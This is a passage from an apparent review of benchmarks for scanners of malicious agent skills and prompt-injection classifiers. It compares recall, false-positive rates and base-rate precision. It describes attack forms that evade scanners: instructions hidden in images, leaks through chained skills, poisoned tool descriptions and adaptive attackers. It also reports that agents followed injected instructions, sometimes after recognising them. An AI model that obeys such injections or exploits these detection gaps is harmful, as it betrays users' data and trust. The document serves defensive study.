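Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard* counts both suspicious and malicious skills as positives in its ranking, and Gandhi and colleagues follow this rule. A scanner can therefore get credit for flagging a skill whose author was only careless. Truong-Le and colleagues would count the same flag as a false alarm because they test only for malicious intent. This narrower target makes their task harder, but it can't explain the low false-positive rate on MalSkillBench, where every skill is either malicious or benign.

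Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, checked most of their malicious labels by running the skills. Of their 3,944 malicious skills, 703 came from real attacks, 27 came from the test suites of existing tools, and a language model generated the other 3,214. Each generated skill went through these steps:

1. The model adapts a harmless skill to include an attack, and lists the evidence that the attack should leave, such as contact with a particular server.
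2. A coding agent in an isolated container loads the skill and receives an ordinary request that fits the skill's advertised purpose.
3. Monitoring software records the agent's network connections, file access and commands, along with its written answer.
4. A fixed rule compares this record with the listed evidence, and a second language model judges whether the attack took effect.
5. The skill enters the benchmark if the rule finds a match or the second model is at least 70% confident. Otherwise the first model gets feedback and tries again, up to three times.

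Of 3,757 candidate skills, 3,214 passed. The pass rate was 94.5% for attacks in code and 75.8% for attacks written as instructions to the agent. Two researchers then examined 300 of the passing skills and agreed with every label.

Researchers who generate attacks also don't have to guess the author's intent, because they asked for the harm themselves. For attacks in prose, Guo and colleagues run the skill and accept it if the agent either follows the malicious instruction or recognises and refuses it. The label therefore means that the text contains an attack, not that an agent would do harm. The method also excludes attacks that do nothing during a short run, so a scanner's recall on the benchmark is weak evidence of how well it detects them.

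The benign labels had no such check. Guo and colleagues took the 4,000 most downloaded skills on ClawHub that had passed the marketplace's security screening. Popularity is reasonable evidence that a skill is harmless, but the screening makes the test easier for scanners like those ClawHub uses, because it has already removed skills they would flag. VirusTotal, which ClawHub uses in its screening, flagged only 4 of the 4,000. The benign skills in *The Devil Wears Markdown* have a similar weakness. Of the 300, 100 came from MalSkillBench and 200 came from a curated public list that the researchers didn't check for security. Some of the alarms counted as false may therefore be correct.

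### The same scanners on different tests

Guo and colleagues also ran Cisco's scanner and OSSGadget, the Microsoft tool collection that includes OSS-Detect-Backdoor, so their results can be compared with those from the 140 skills.

| Scanner | Recall and false-positive rate, Truong-Le and colleagues | Recall and false-positive rate, Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco, no language model | 91% and 55% | 36% and 10% |
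| Cisco, with a language model | 85% and 67% (Qwen3 8B) | 93% and 37% (GPT-5.4-mini) |
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor / OSSGadget | 33% and 28% | 97% and 90% |

Recall for the Microsoft tool changes from 33% to 97%, and its false-positive rate rises just as steeply. The difference seems to come from how many alerts the researchers required to flag a skill. Truong-Le and colleagues required six, but at least half of their benign skills had one or more, so a threshold of one would have produced far more flags. The opposite may have happened with Cisco's scanner, for which they counted even a single minor alert. Two groups can therefore publish very different figures for a tool that behaved similarly in both studies.

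A scanner's measured recall also depends on the mix of attacks in the test set. Of the 703 real malicious skills in MalSkillBench, 81% came from two accounts, and 86% instruct the user or agent to install a fake program first. VirusTotal, which is good at recognising malware of this kind, caught 87.9% of the real skills but only 21.6% of the whole malicious set, which has many more kinds of attack. Snyk Agent Scan's recall fell from 77.2% on the real skills to 28.7% on the whole set, while that of Tencent's scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, rose from 74.0% to 86.6%. A buyer who wants protection from the attacks of early 2026 would have good reason to rank these tools differently from one who worries about new kinds of attack.

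Most scanners caught a smaller share of attacks written in prose than of attacks written in code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of the attacks in code and 74.8% of those in prose, and Cisco's scanner without a language model caught 46.9% and 18.7%. The strongest detector, Sentry's Skill Scanner with a language model, caught 97.6% of the attacks in prose and wrongly flagged 23% of the benign skills. *MalSkillBench* states in its abstract that even the strongest detector collapses on prompt injection, but the detailed results don't support this.

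### Models and tuning

SkillTrustBench provides the clearest evidence about the choice of model, because Tencent Zhuque Lab kept AI-Infra-Guard fixed and changed only the model behind it. The false-positive rate was 6.6% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 18.7% with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 is not a weak model, so strength alone doesn't explain the difference. Tencent Zhuque Lab says GPT-5.5 tends to raise false alarms rather than miss attacks, while Gemini 3.5 Flash is more likely to let skills pass. Some of the apparent difference in quality between scanners may therefore come from how readily their models flag skills, which instructions or a different threshold could adjust.

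A very small model, however, may fail to understand what a skill is for, and that purpose is what distinguishes research-lookup from a skill that steals data. *The Devil Wears Markdown* used Qwen3 8B both in Cisco's scanner and as the investigator in the researchers' own system, and both systems produced many false alarms when they had only the skill's files to go on. Model choice is therefore a plausible reason for much of the gap between the two groups' results from reading the files alone.

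Tuning can also inflate a score. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, a separate project with a similar name, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) merged 13 public collections into one set of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign skills. They removed hundreds of duplicates and found 34 skills that were labelled malicious in one collection and benign in another. They then trained simple classifiers on the words in the skills. When the skills were split at random into training and test sets, the best classifier had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for malicious and benign skills) of 0.93. Its score fell to 0.67 when the test skills came from collections it had not seen. In that test it still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills, but it also flagged 62.4% of the benign ones.

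The classifier had evidently learned partly how each collection looks, rather than what makes a skill malicious. The same problem could affect Truong-Le and colleagues' detector, because their test skills came from the same three sources as their development skills. One source supplied half of the malicious skills and no benign ones, and another supplied two-thirds of the benign skills and no malicious ones. A rule refined on the development set might therefore work partly by recognising the source.

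Gandhi and colleagues did not train a classifier, so their scanner is less likely to be fitted to a particular collection of skills. But they don't describe how they kept the two benchmarks separate from the development of their rules and prompts. Their result on the 556 skills is also not the best published. With the same model, Tencent Zhuque Lab's own tool reached a recall of 99.7% and an F1 of 0.985. On MalSkillBench, which Tencent did not make, that tool had a recall of 86.6% and a false-positive rate of 15.5%. It used a different model there, so Tencent's familiarity with the 556 skills is only one possible reason for the drop in recall.

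Nobody has yet separated these causes. That would require running both groups' systems on the same skills, with the same language model and the same definition of "malicious". On present evidence, the poor results mainly apply to general-purpose rules and very small models, and the good ones show that a capable model can recognise most attacks in public collections by reading the skills. Neither group tested its scanner against attackers who adapt to it. Their test sets also contain at least as many malicious skills as benign ones. Malicious skills are much rarer on a marketplace, so the same false-positive rate would mean much lower precision there.

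### Content the scanners did not inspect

A scanner cannot judge what it doesn't read. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) tests skills that include pictures, such as screenshots showing the agent which button to press. Its makers took 28 clean skills and built 36 compromised versions in which the harmful instructions are in the pictures and never appear in the text. They ran five scanners on both groups with default settings:

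| Scanner | Clean skills flagged (of 28) | Compromised skills flagged (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| SkillFortify | 7.1% | 5.6% |
| GoPlus AgentGuard | 10.7% | 8.3% |
| AgentVerus Scanner | 10.7% | 8.3% |
| ClawGuard Auditor | 14.3% | 11.1% |

No scanner flagged more than 11.1% of the compromised skills, and even that figure overstates what the scanners detected. Each scanner flagged the same number of compromised skills as clean ones. Cisco's scanner, for example, flagged one of each, and ClawGuard Auditor flagged four of each. The percentages are lower for the compromised group only because it is larger. The researchers compared the alerts by hand and found that most concerned content already present in the clean versions.

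The pictures influenced agents, which attempted the harmful action in 43.1% of trials across nine combinations of model and agent software. The rate ranged from 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code to 81.5% for GPT-5.6-sol in Codex.

The five scanners mainly examine text and code, so these results show a gap in coverage and provide little evidence about how well scanners judge what they read. Many language models can read images, so a scanner could pass the pictures to one of them and judge the contents like any other instruction. *MMSkillRisk* doesn't test such a scanner, and the model's judgement could still be wrong.

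Long instructions can create a similar gap. When Gandhi and colleagues scanned 1,587 skills from popular GitHub repositories, 34 had instructions that exceeded the language model's input limit. Their scanner marks such reviews as incomplete, which is better than passing the skill based on the fixed rules alone.

Most scanners also examine one skill at a time, so they can miss leaks that occur only when individually harmless skills are combined. In an example from Gandhi and colleagues, a backup skill copies a user's keys into a shared folder, and a debugging skill uploads recent files from that folder to a public site. The second part of their scanner maps how installed skills pass data to one another. In tests, it flagged 665 of 668 risky combinations and 9 of 657 harmless ones. A language model given the skills' text without the map flagged 657 of the risky combinations, but also 362 of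 the harmless ones. A marketplace can't run this check in full before publishing a skill, because it doesn't know which other skills each user will have installed.

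## Controlled tests of classifiers for prompts and tool text

Many detectors judge a single prompt, tool description, or tool output rather than a whole skill. Some are small trained classifiers, and others are general language models that developers prompt to classify the text. Skills consist largely of the same kind of prose, so tests of these detectors are also evidence about model-based skill scanners.

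### From a text to a verdict

To build a classifier, a developer usually takes a small language model that has already learned from general text and trains it further on texts labelled "malicious" or "benign". Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, describes a typical design, which uses a model called DeBERTa:

1. The program splits the text into tokens and keeps at most 256 of them.
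2. DeBERTa converts the tokens into a list of numbers that represents the text as a whole.
3. A final layer combines these numbers into two totals, z_m for "malicious" and z_b for "benign".
4. During training, the program compares the totals with the correct label and adjusts the whole model slightly, so that the correct total would come out higher. Akhi goes through all 4,212 training texts twice.

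A formula turns the two totals into a score between 0 and 1:

score = e^(z_m) / (e^(z_m) + e^(z_b))

If the totals are 2 and 0, the score is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1) = 0.88. The detector flags this text if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.95. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lowers recall. A score of 0.88 doesn't mean an 88% chance of malice, partly because nearly half of the training texts were malicious, a far higher share than among the texts a scanner would process in use.

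A language-model judge needs no labelled examples. The developer writes a question about the text, and the model answers it. In *MCP-Guard*, Xing, Qi and colleagues (2025) ask for a one-word answer of "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure", which leaves no threshold to adjust. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) calculates a score from the probabilities the judge assigns to "Yes" and "No" as the first word of its answer. If they are 0.3 and 0.6, the score is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6) = 0.33.

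### Fifteen detectors on the text that agents read

Developers often choose a detector by its score on a public benchmark. Liu examined whether those scores predict how well the detector works on the text an agent receives from its tools. The study covered fifteen detectors and two judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The judges also received the user's request.

Two of the benchmarks simulate agents at work. AgentDojo has tasks in office software, travel, banking and messaging, and τ-bench has customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. Both supply the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model, so the recorded outputs were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the data, ran the same calls again, and labelled an output malicious if it differed from the clean version. Liu had first tried searching the outputs for the exact words of the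 attack, but this mislabelled many malicious outputs as benign because AgentDojo changes the line breaks.

| Set | Benign | Malicious | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 7,504 | – | Software documentation, emails, web pages |
| AgentDojo, clean | 339 | – | Tool outputs |
| AgentDojo, first attack set | 585 | 432 | Tool outputs, three attack wordings |
| AgentDojo, second attack set | 975 | 720 | Tool outputs, five other wordings |
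| τ-bench | 1,533 | 584 | Customer service records, with attacks from a collection called InjecAgent |
| BIPIA | 1,200 | 2,435 | Emails, tables and answers about code |

The main measure is recall at a 1% false-positive rate. To calculate it, Liu raises a detector's threshold until it flags only 1% of the benign texts, then measures the share of malicious texts it still flags. The false-positive rate has to be low because an agent reads many tool outputs in one task, and a single false alarm can stop it. At its usual threshold, the detector PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the clean AgentDojo outputs, including the message "Password updated." These false alarms would have interrupted 59.8% of the tasks.

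The table shows seven of the detectors and both judges. The false-positive rates are for clean outputs at the usual threshold of 0.5, and the AgentDojo recall is for the first attack set.

| Detector | False-positive rate, AgentDojo | False-positive rate, τ-bench | Recall at 1%, AgentDojo | Recall at 1%, τ-bench | Recall at 1%, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
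| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen judge | – | 4.4% | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama judge | – | 5.4% | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

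Of the fifteen detectors, PIGuard was the best on BIPIA but nearly useless on AgentDojo. The rank correlation between these two benchmarks was 0.01, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Between AgentDojo and τ-bench it was 0.28. Fifteen detectors are too few to rule out a moderate relation, but a buyer could not rely on a ranking from one benchmark to hold on another. Rankings by false alarms were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between AgentDojo and τ-bench.

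Every detector in the table had somewhat higher recall on AgentDojo's second attack set than on its first, so new attack wording alone did not lower recall. The large changes in results came when the surrounding text and the source of the attacks both changed.

### Choosing the threshold afterwards

Liu sets each detector's threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on the same benign texts used to calculate the results, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. A company has to choose its threshold before it sees the text its agents will read, so it has no guarantee of a 1% rate on that text. For example, at a threshold of 0.5, ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of the emails in Liu's general collection, so a company that tested it on emails would have expected about one false alarm in a hundred. At the same threshold, it flagged 30.1% of the AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of those from τ-bench.

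A threshold chosen this way can also depend on a handful of texts. One per cent of the 585 benign outputs in the first AgentDojo attack set is fewer than six. The Llama judge gave a few of the benign outputs high scores, so the 95% interval for its recall of 55.3% runs from 26.6% to 75.2%.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a stricter procedure from another evaluation, which fixes one threshold in advance and tests it on collections not used in training. Some detectors may do well under this procedure. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) presents a detector for one family of attacks, instructions that wait for a trigger. The paper sets the threshold once, on company emails, and keeps it for four other collections, including Wikipedia articles and web pages. On short extracts from these collections, a malicious text scored higher than a benign one in at least 99.96% of random pairs. With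 so little overlap between the scores, the exact threshold matters less. A general detector has a harder task because it must recognise every kind of attack.

### Text unlike the training data

According to Liu, the results swing because a detector works on text whose form resembles its training data. PIGuard's published training data contains 1,116 BIPIA texts, which are complete emails, tables and code answers, with and without attacks. It includes none of the attacks in Liu's BIPIA test, but those attacks come from the same benchmark and appear in the same kinds of document.

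PIGuard's training data also includes 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts, not inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs that carried one of these attacks and 55.8% of those with one of the other nine. Training on the text of an attack evidently didn't help it detect the same text inside a tool output. Horizon-Labs had the best recall on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found no overlap between their attacks and its training data. It was trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions.

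The comparison within PIGuard is convincing, even though nine attacks are few. Horizon-Labs is weaker evidence because it differs from PIGuard in other ways too. It is newer and larger, and it reads up to 2,048 tokens at a time instead of 512. Prompt Guard 2 also fits the explanation less well, since its documentation mentions no training on agent data, yet it caught more than half of the attacks on both agent benchmarks.

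Akhi's experiment isolates the effect of training data better, because it changes the data and keeps the model the same. The classifier scored 100% on a random tenth of the texts, which had been set aside before training. Accuracy fell to 75.5% on a test in which most of the attacks were of three kinds that Akhi had withheld from training. Adding 24 examples of the two largest kinds to the training data raised accuracy on a subset of that test from 66.7% to 96.5%.

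That repair also increased false alarms. Akhi wrote 50 harmless texts in the same unusual format as one of the withheld kinds. The classifier wrongly flagged 8% of them before the repair and 91% afterwards. Because the added examples were all malicious, it had learned to treat the format itself as the sign of an attack. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports a related weakness in a detector that had an F1 above 0.98 on held-out data but blocked about a third of one set of harmless, security-related texts.

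Mixing many sources does not solve the problem either. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets, totalling 105,000 texts, and trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activity as it read them. With random splits, the classifiers scored a malicious text above a benign one in 99.6% of pairs. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the figure fell to 91.2%. With three other language models, the gap was 8 to 16.5 percentage points. Most of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a classifier could do well by recognising the dataset, as Wang and colleagues' classifiers for skills partly did. None of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried closed the gap.

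### Tests on tool descriptions

Results for tool outputs may not carry over to tool descriptions, which an agent reads before it uses a tool. In *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark of poisoned descriptions, ordinary prompt injections became much less effective when the researchers moved them into a description. Researchers build their own attacks for these tests because real examples are scarce. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports six suspicious descriptions from a large public registry, four of which were demonstrations.

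Xing and colleagues tested their own system, MCP-Guard, which combines fixed patterns, a trained classifier and a language-model judge. The test had 432 malicious items and 621 benign tool descriptions. These counts follow from the percentages they published:

| Detector | Malicious items flagged | Benign descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns | 168 (38.9%) | 4 (0.6%) |
| Trained classifier | 404 (93.5%) | 14 (2.3%) |
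| Judge alone, GPT-4o-mini | 419 (97.0%) | 36 (5.8%) |
| Judge alone, Llama 3 8B | 177 (41.0%) | 4 (0.6%) |
| Judge alone, Gemma 7B | 392 (90.7%) | 593 (95.5%) |
| All three parts, with GPT-4o-mini | 430 (99.5%) | 40 (6.4%) |
| MCP-Scan | 370 (85.6%) | 1 (0.2%) |

The full system misses two attacks, compared with 28 for the classifier alone, but it raises 26 more false alarms. MCP-Scan raises fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. The classifier's figures are probably too good, since its training and test items came from the same sources. The benign descriptions came from a catalogue of real tools, while Xing and colleagues assembled the attacks using public lists and GPT-4, so a classifier could again score well by telling the sources apart.

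In *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks*, Mattsson, Nyberg and colleagues (2026) report that three trained classifiers correctly sorted all 142 tool descriptions in their test, while Cisco's pattern rules caught 10 of the 48 malicious ones. All the attacks came from MCPTox and all the benign texts from public code repositories. One of the classifiers uses only word frequencies, and its perfect score suggests that the task was easy. In another, "must" and "should" were among the words that counted most towards a malicious verdict, although honest descriptions can also contain them. Mattsson and colleagues warn that the models will struggle with attacks that differ substantially from MCPTox.

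Patterns did somewhat better in Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*. Their scanner rejected 20 of 45 attack scenarios and flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions from public servers. Six of those nine directed the model to a related tool, as in "Use read_text_file instead". Some of the missed attacks were not in the description, so no scanner of descriptions could have caught them. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't test a trained classifier or a judge on these scenarios, though doing so would have been a useful check on the near-perfect scores from the other two studies.

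### Whether stronger models will close the gap

Most of these detectors are much smaller than the best language models of late 2026, so their errors may simply reflect poor reading comprehension. The best test of this is *BrowseSafe++*, in which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked sixteen language models to find injections in 18,350 web pages. Half of the pages carried an injection, usually one from a real website, and the other half were the same pages without it. They also trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard. The table gives results for pages in HTML. The recall figures are approximate, calculated from the published accuracy and false-positive rates.

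| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 1.4% |

The stronger models classify pages more accurately. Haiku 4.5 flags two-thirds of the clean pages, and Llama 3.1 8B misses almost every attack. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 avoid both extremes, but Astra still flags one clean page in seven, and Opus 5.5 misses one attack in five. All the models received the same prompt, and a better one might improve the balance between false alarms and missed attacks. Fomin found that one judge's recall on injections ranged from 11% to 93% depending on the prompt's wording.

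BrowseSafe-Guard has only 0.8 billion parameters, but its lead is less impressive than it looks because it trained on 29,500 pairs of pages from the same collection. The collection also gives the language models an advantage because of how Chen and colleagues filtered it. Three strong models each voted twice on whether a page contained an injection, and the page was kept only if at least four of the six votes were yes. The test therefore leaves out most attacks that strong models cannot recognise, and its recall figures don't measure how well classifiers detect them.

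All the results in these tables are for fixed attacks. When Chen and colleagues let an automated attacker revise its injections after each failure, it succeeded on between 31% and 95% of tasks against seven agents, up from at most 4%.

Other errors come from missing context, which a detector can't recover by reading the text more carefully, as the example of Ana and Ben showed. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), the missing context is the user's request. The same sentence in a document can be an attack or a legitimate command, depending on whether the user asked the agent to follow the document's instructions. Software that screens tool outputs can give the detector that request, but a marketplace that scans a tool description or a skill can't, because no user has made a request yet.

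Extra context helps only if the detector can use it. When Liu told Sheltron that a text came from a tool call, rather than leaving the source unspecified, false alarms on τ-bench fell from 85.6% to 4.4%. When Liu added the user's request, they rose to 69.7%, perhaps because the model had never learned to use one. The two judges also had the request, but they caught at most a fifth of the BIPIA attacks that contain instructions for an unrelated, harmless task. This could be because the judges read the text poorly or because of how Liu worded the question, which Liu did not vary.

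The third source of error is that a judge has to read the attacker's text, which can influence its verdict. The judge may still need that text for context. In one test in *Just Ask Jev* (2026), the judge model Jev had to decide whether an attack on another model had succeeded. The reply "access granted" meant that the attack had succeeded only if the attacker had not entered the right code, but Jev was at first given only the reply. Its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was 0.095. Adding the attacker's input raised the F1 to 0.716 but made Jev slightly worse at ranking successful attacks above failed ones, which the paper attributes to the influence of the attacker's text. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes several ways in which text has manipulated the models judging it.

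A judge that can only return a verdict is safer to expose to untrusted text than an agent, since the worst it can do is return the wrong verdict. It may also detect injections that the same model misses while working on a task. Chen and colleagues found that in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page when asked to classify it. This is a good reason to run a separate check, even with the same model.

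A model can recognise an attack and still follow it. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests of agents, Claude Sonnet 5 followed only 10 attacks, but in 4 of these it had first identified the text as a prompt injection. Resistance has improved at some companies. Anthropic's three newest models in the study followed fewer than 2% of the attacks, compared with 12.5% and 14.5% for two older ones, but the rate for Mistral's large models rose from 21.6% to 43.7% between generations. These figures are for agents, and nobody has run the same comparison with the models acting as judges, but they give little reason to assume that a newer judge will be harder to manipulate.

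## Calculations: what happens when real attacks are rare

Attacks are much rarer on a marketplace than in most test collections, so a scanner with the same recall and false-positive rate has lower precision on the marketplace, by an amount that can be calculated.

### From recall to precision

Suppose a scanner reads N skills. Let b be the base rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. N × b of the skills are malicious, and the scanner flags N × b × R of those. The other N × (1 − b) are benign, and it flags N × (1 − b) × F of them. Precision is the first group of flagged skills as a share of both groups, and N cancels out:

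precision = b × R / (b × R + (1 − b) × F)

A test measures how likely a scanner is to flag a malicious skill, but a reviewer wants to know how likely a flagged skill is to be malicious. Bayes' rule converts the first probability into the second.

The ratio of true alerts to false ones has a simpler form:

true alerts / false alerts = b / (1 − b) × R / F

The first factor depends only on the marketplace and the second only on the scanner. If malicious skills become ten times rarer, R / F has to become about ten times larger to keep precision the same. For a scanner with a recall of 0.85, catching every malicious skill would multiply R / F by only about 1.18, so nearly all of the improvement has to come from fewer false alarms.

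### A million audit records a day

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a 2000 journal article that extends a 1999 conference paper, is the standard application of this rule to computer security. It begins with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 are sick and 99 of them test positive, but so do 9,999 of the healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick. People often guess far higher because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

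Axelsson then imagines a small office network that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day, each describing an event on a computer. There are two intrusions a day, and each affects about ten records, so about 20 of the million records come from intrusions. The table shows the formula's results for a detector that classifies one record at a time.

| Recall | False-positive rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
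|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 14 | 10 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |

Losing 30% of the recall lowers precision by nine percentage points. Raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000, which would look excellent in most test reports, makes 98% of alerts false.

Axelsson wants at least half the alarms to be real, because a security officer who keeps finding nothing will start to ignore them. No experiments had tested this in intrusion detection, so Axelsson relies on studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and ships. These suggest that most people would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false.

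The maximum false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 assumes that 1 in 50,000 skills is malicious. The more common malicious skills are in a marketplace, the higher the false-positive rate it can tolerate.

### Estimates of the base rate

Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two community registries in January 2026 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16%. They first searched the text and scripts for suspicious patterns, using a language model to help read the instructions, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in a container with fake passwords and keys, and 762 did something suspicious, such as sending a fake key to an outside address. Two researchers independently reviewed all 762, and a skill counted as malicious only if both judged it to be.

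The true share of malicious skills is probably higher. The researchers checked a sample of 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks the procedure had missed. If that rate holds for all 4,130, there were about 78 more malicious skills, which raises the share to 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that did not fire during the 60-second run. If that rate also holds for all 4,130 and every skill with such a trigger was malicious, the share would be about 4%. The researchers also never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

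Of the 157 skills, one publisher accounted for 85, each imitating a different brand. Without that publisher, the share falls to 0.07%. The share was 0.08% on one registry and 0.19% on the other.

Other counts from 2026 are mostly higher. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, gives the total number of skills among which Snyk's reviewers confirmed 76 as malicious. Koc and colleagues recorded ClawHub's own verdicts. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports a count by the antivirus company ESET. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) covers listings on ClawHub and on skillsmp, one of the registries that Liu and colleagues used.

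| Source | Skills | Malicious | Share | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% | Suspicious behaviour in a container, then two reviewers |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 206 | 0.31% | The marketplace's final verdict |
| ESET, in Expert Insights | about 900,000 | over 3,000 | 0.33% | The company's classification |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% | Reviewers' confirmation of flagged skills |
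| *Beyond Maliciousness* | about 6,300 | 206 | 3.3% | The study's verdict on each listing |

The highest share is about twenty times the lowest. (That two of the studies arrived at 206 is a coincidence.)

Differing definitions explain part of the spread. Counting suspicious listings too raises the share in *Beyond Maliciousness* from 3.3% to 5.4%, and ESET's from 0.33% to about 3%. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, flagged 26.1% of skills, but they were looking for potentially risky patterns, which careless skill developers also produce.

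Results also depend on what is counted. Snyk's *Technical Report* (2026) counts a malicious skill again each time someone republishes it under a new name, which raises the total. It also notes that reviewers did not have time to examine every flagged skill, which lowers the total. *Context Matters* (2026) warns against labelling a whole code repository malicious because a scanner flagged one skill in it. If a scanner wrongly flags 5% of harmless skills and its errors are independent, a repository with ten harmless skills has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

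The third reason is selection bias. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on 35,878 skills submitted to the company. People are more likely to submit files they already distrust, so the malicious share of these submissions is a poor estimate of the share on a marketplace. Some reports count malicious skills without giving the total number available. Pogorelec's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) covers skills for OpenClaw, the agent that ClawHub serves, but 575 could be a large or a tiny share of those available.

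Finally, false alarms can inflate the estimated base rate. A classifier that wrongly labelled 0.33% of harmless skills as malicious would report about 3,000 malicious skills among 900,000 even if there were none. ESET's count may be right, but an automated count this low is only informative if people have checked a sample of the positives. The count by Liu and colleagues is more trustworthy in this respect, and the registries removed 147 of the 157 skills within 30 days of hearing about them.

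The share that matters to a user is also the malicious share of installations, not of listings. It would be lower if people mostly installed popular skills and those were safer, but *Beyond Maliciousness* found that popularity did not screen out threats, and that it was positively associated with them on one of the two marketplaces and negatively on the other.

### A marketplace of 100,000 skills

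Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 skills, of which 200 are malicious, a base rate of 0.2%, which is close to the more careful estimates. Its scanner has a recall of 0.85 and wrongly flags 5 of every 60 benign skills, as Truong-Le and colleagues' full pipeline did in its test.

- True alerts: 200 × 0.85 = 170
- False alerts: 99,800 × 5/60 = about 8,317
- Precision: 170 / (170 + 8,317) = 2.0%

In the test, the same pipeline had a precision of 93% because 80 of the 140 skills were malicious. For half of the marketplace's alerts to be real, only 170 could be false, which requires a false-positive rate of 170 / 99,800 = 0.17%, about one forty-ninth of the measured rate.

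The scanner that Gandhi and colleagues tested did much better on MalSkillBench, with a recall of 91.0% and a false-positive rate of 1.2%. The next table gives the precision of both at several base rates, assuming their recall and false-positive rates stay the same as in the tests.

| Base rate | Recall 85%, false-positive rate 8.3% | Recall 91%, false-positive rate 1.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 1.6% | 10.8% |
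| 0.2% | 2.0% | 13.2% |
| 1.9% | 16.5% | 59.5% |
| 3.3% | 25.8% | 72.1% |
| 50% | 91.1% | 98.7% |

The better scanner is already usable if the higher estimates of the base rate are right, because most of its alerts would be real. If the lower estimates are right, about seven or eight of every nine alerts would be false. A marketplace would therefore do well to measure its own base rate by having people review a random sample.

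A scanner with low precision can still reduce risk. In the example, the first scanner passes 91,483 benign skills and 30 malicious ones. A user who installs a random skill from those that passed has a 1 in 3,050 chance of getting a malicious one, compared with 1 in 500 before scanning. Of the skills that passed, 99.97% are benign, but that figure is much less impressive than it sounds because 99.8% of all the skills were benign before scanning.

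Prompt classifiers also lose precision when attacks are rare. *PIDS-Bench* calculates that its strongest classifier has a precision of 0.893 when the ratio of benign prompts to injections is 90 to 10, but only 0.070 at 999 to 1, the ratio it treats as realistic. A second classifier's precision falls from 0.813 to 0.038 between the same ratios. About half of the prompts in the benchmark's ordinary test were injections, so the high F1 scores there don't reflect this drop.

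### How many harmless skills a test needs

The false-positive rate in the marketplace example comes from a test on only 60 benign skills, of which the pipeline flagged five. With a different 60, it might have flagged two or nine. The 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 3% to 18%. At a recall of 0.85, the precision on the marketplace could therefore be anywhere from 1% to 6%.

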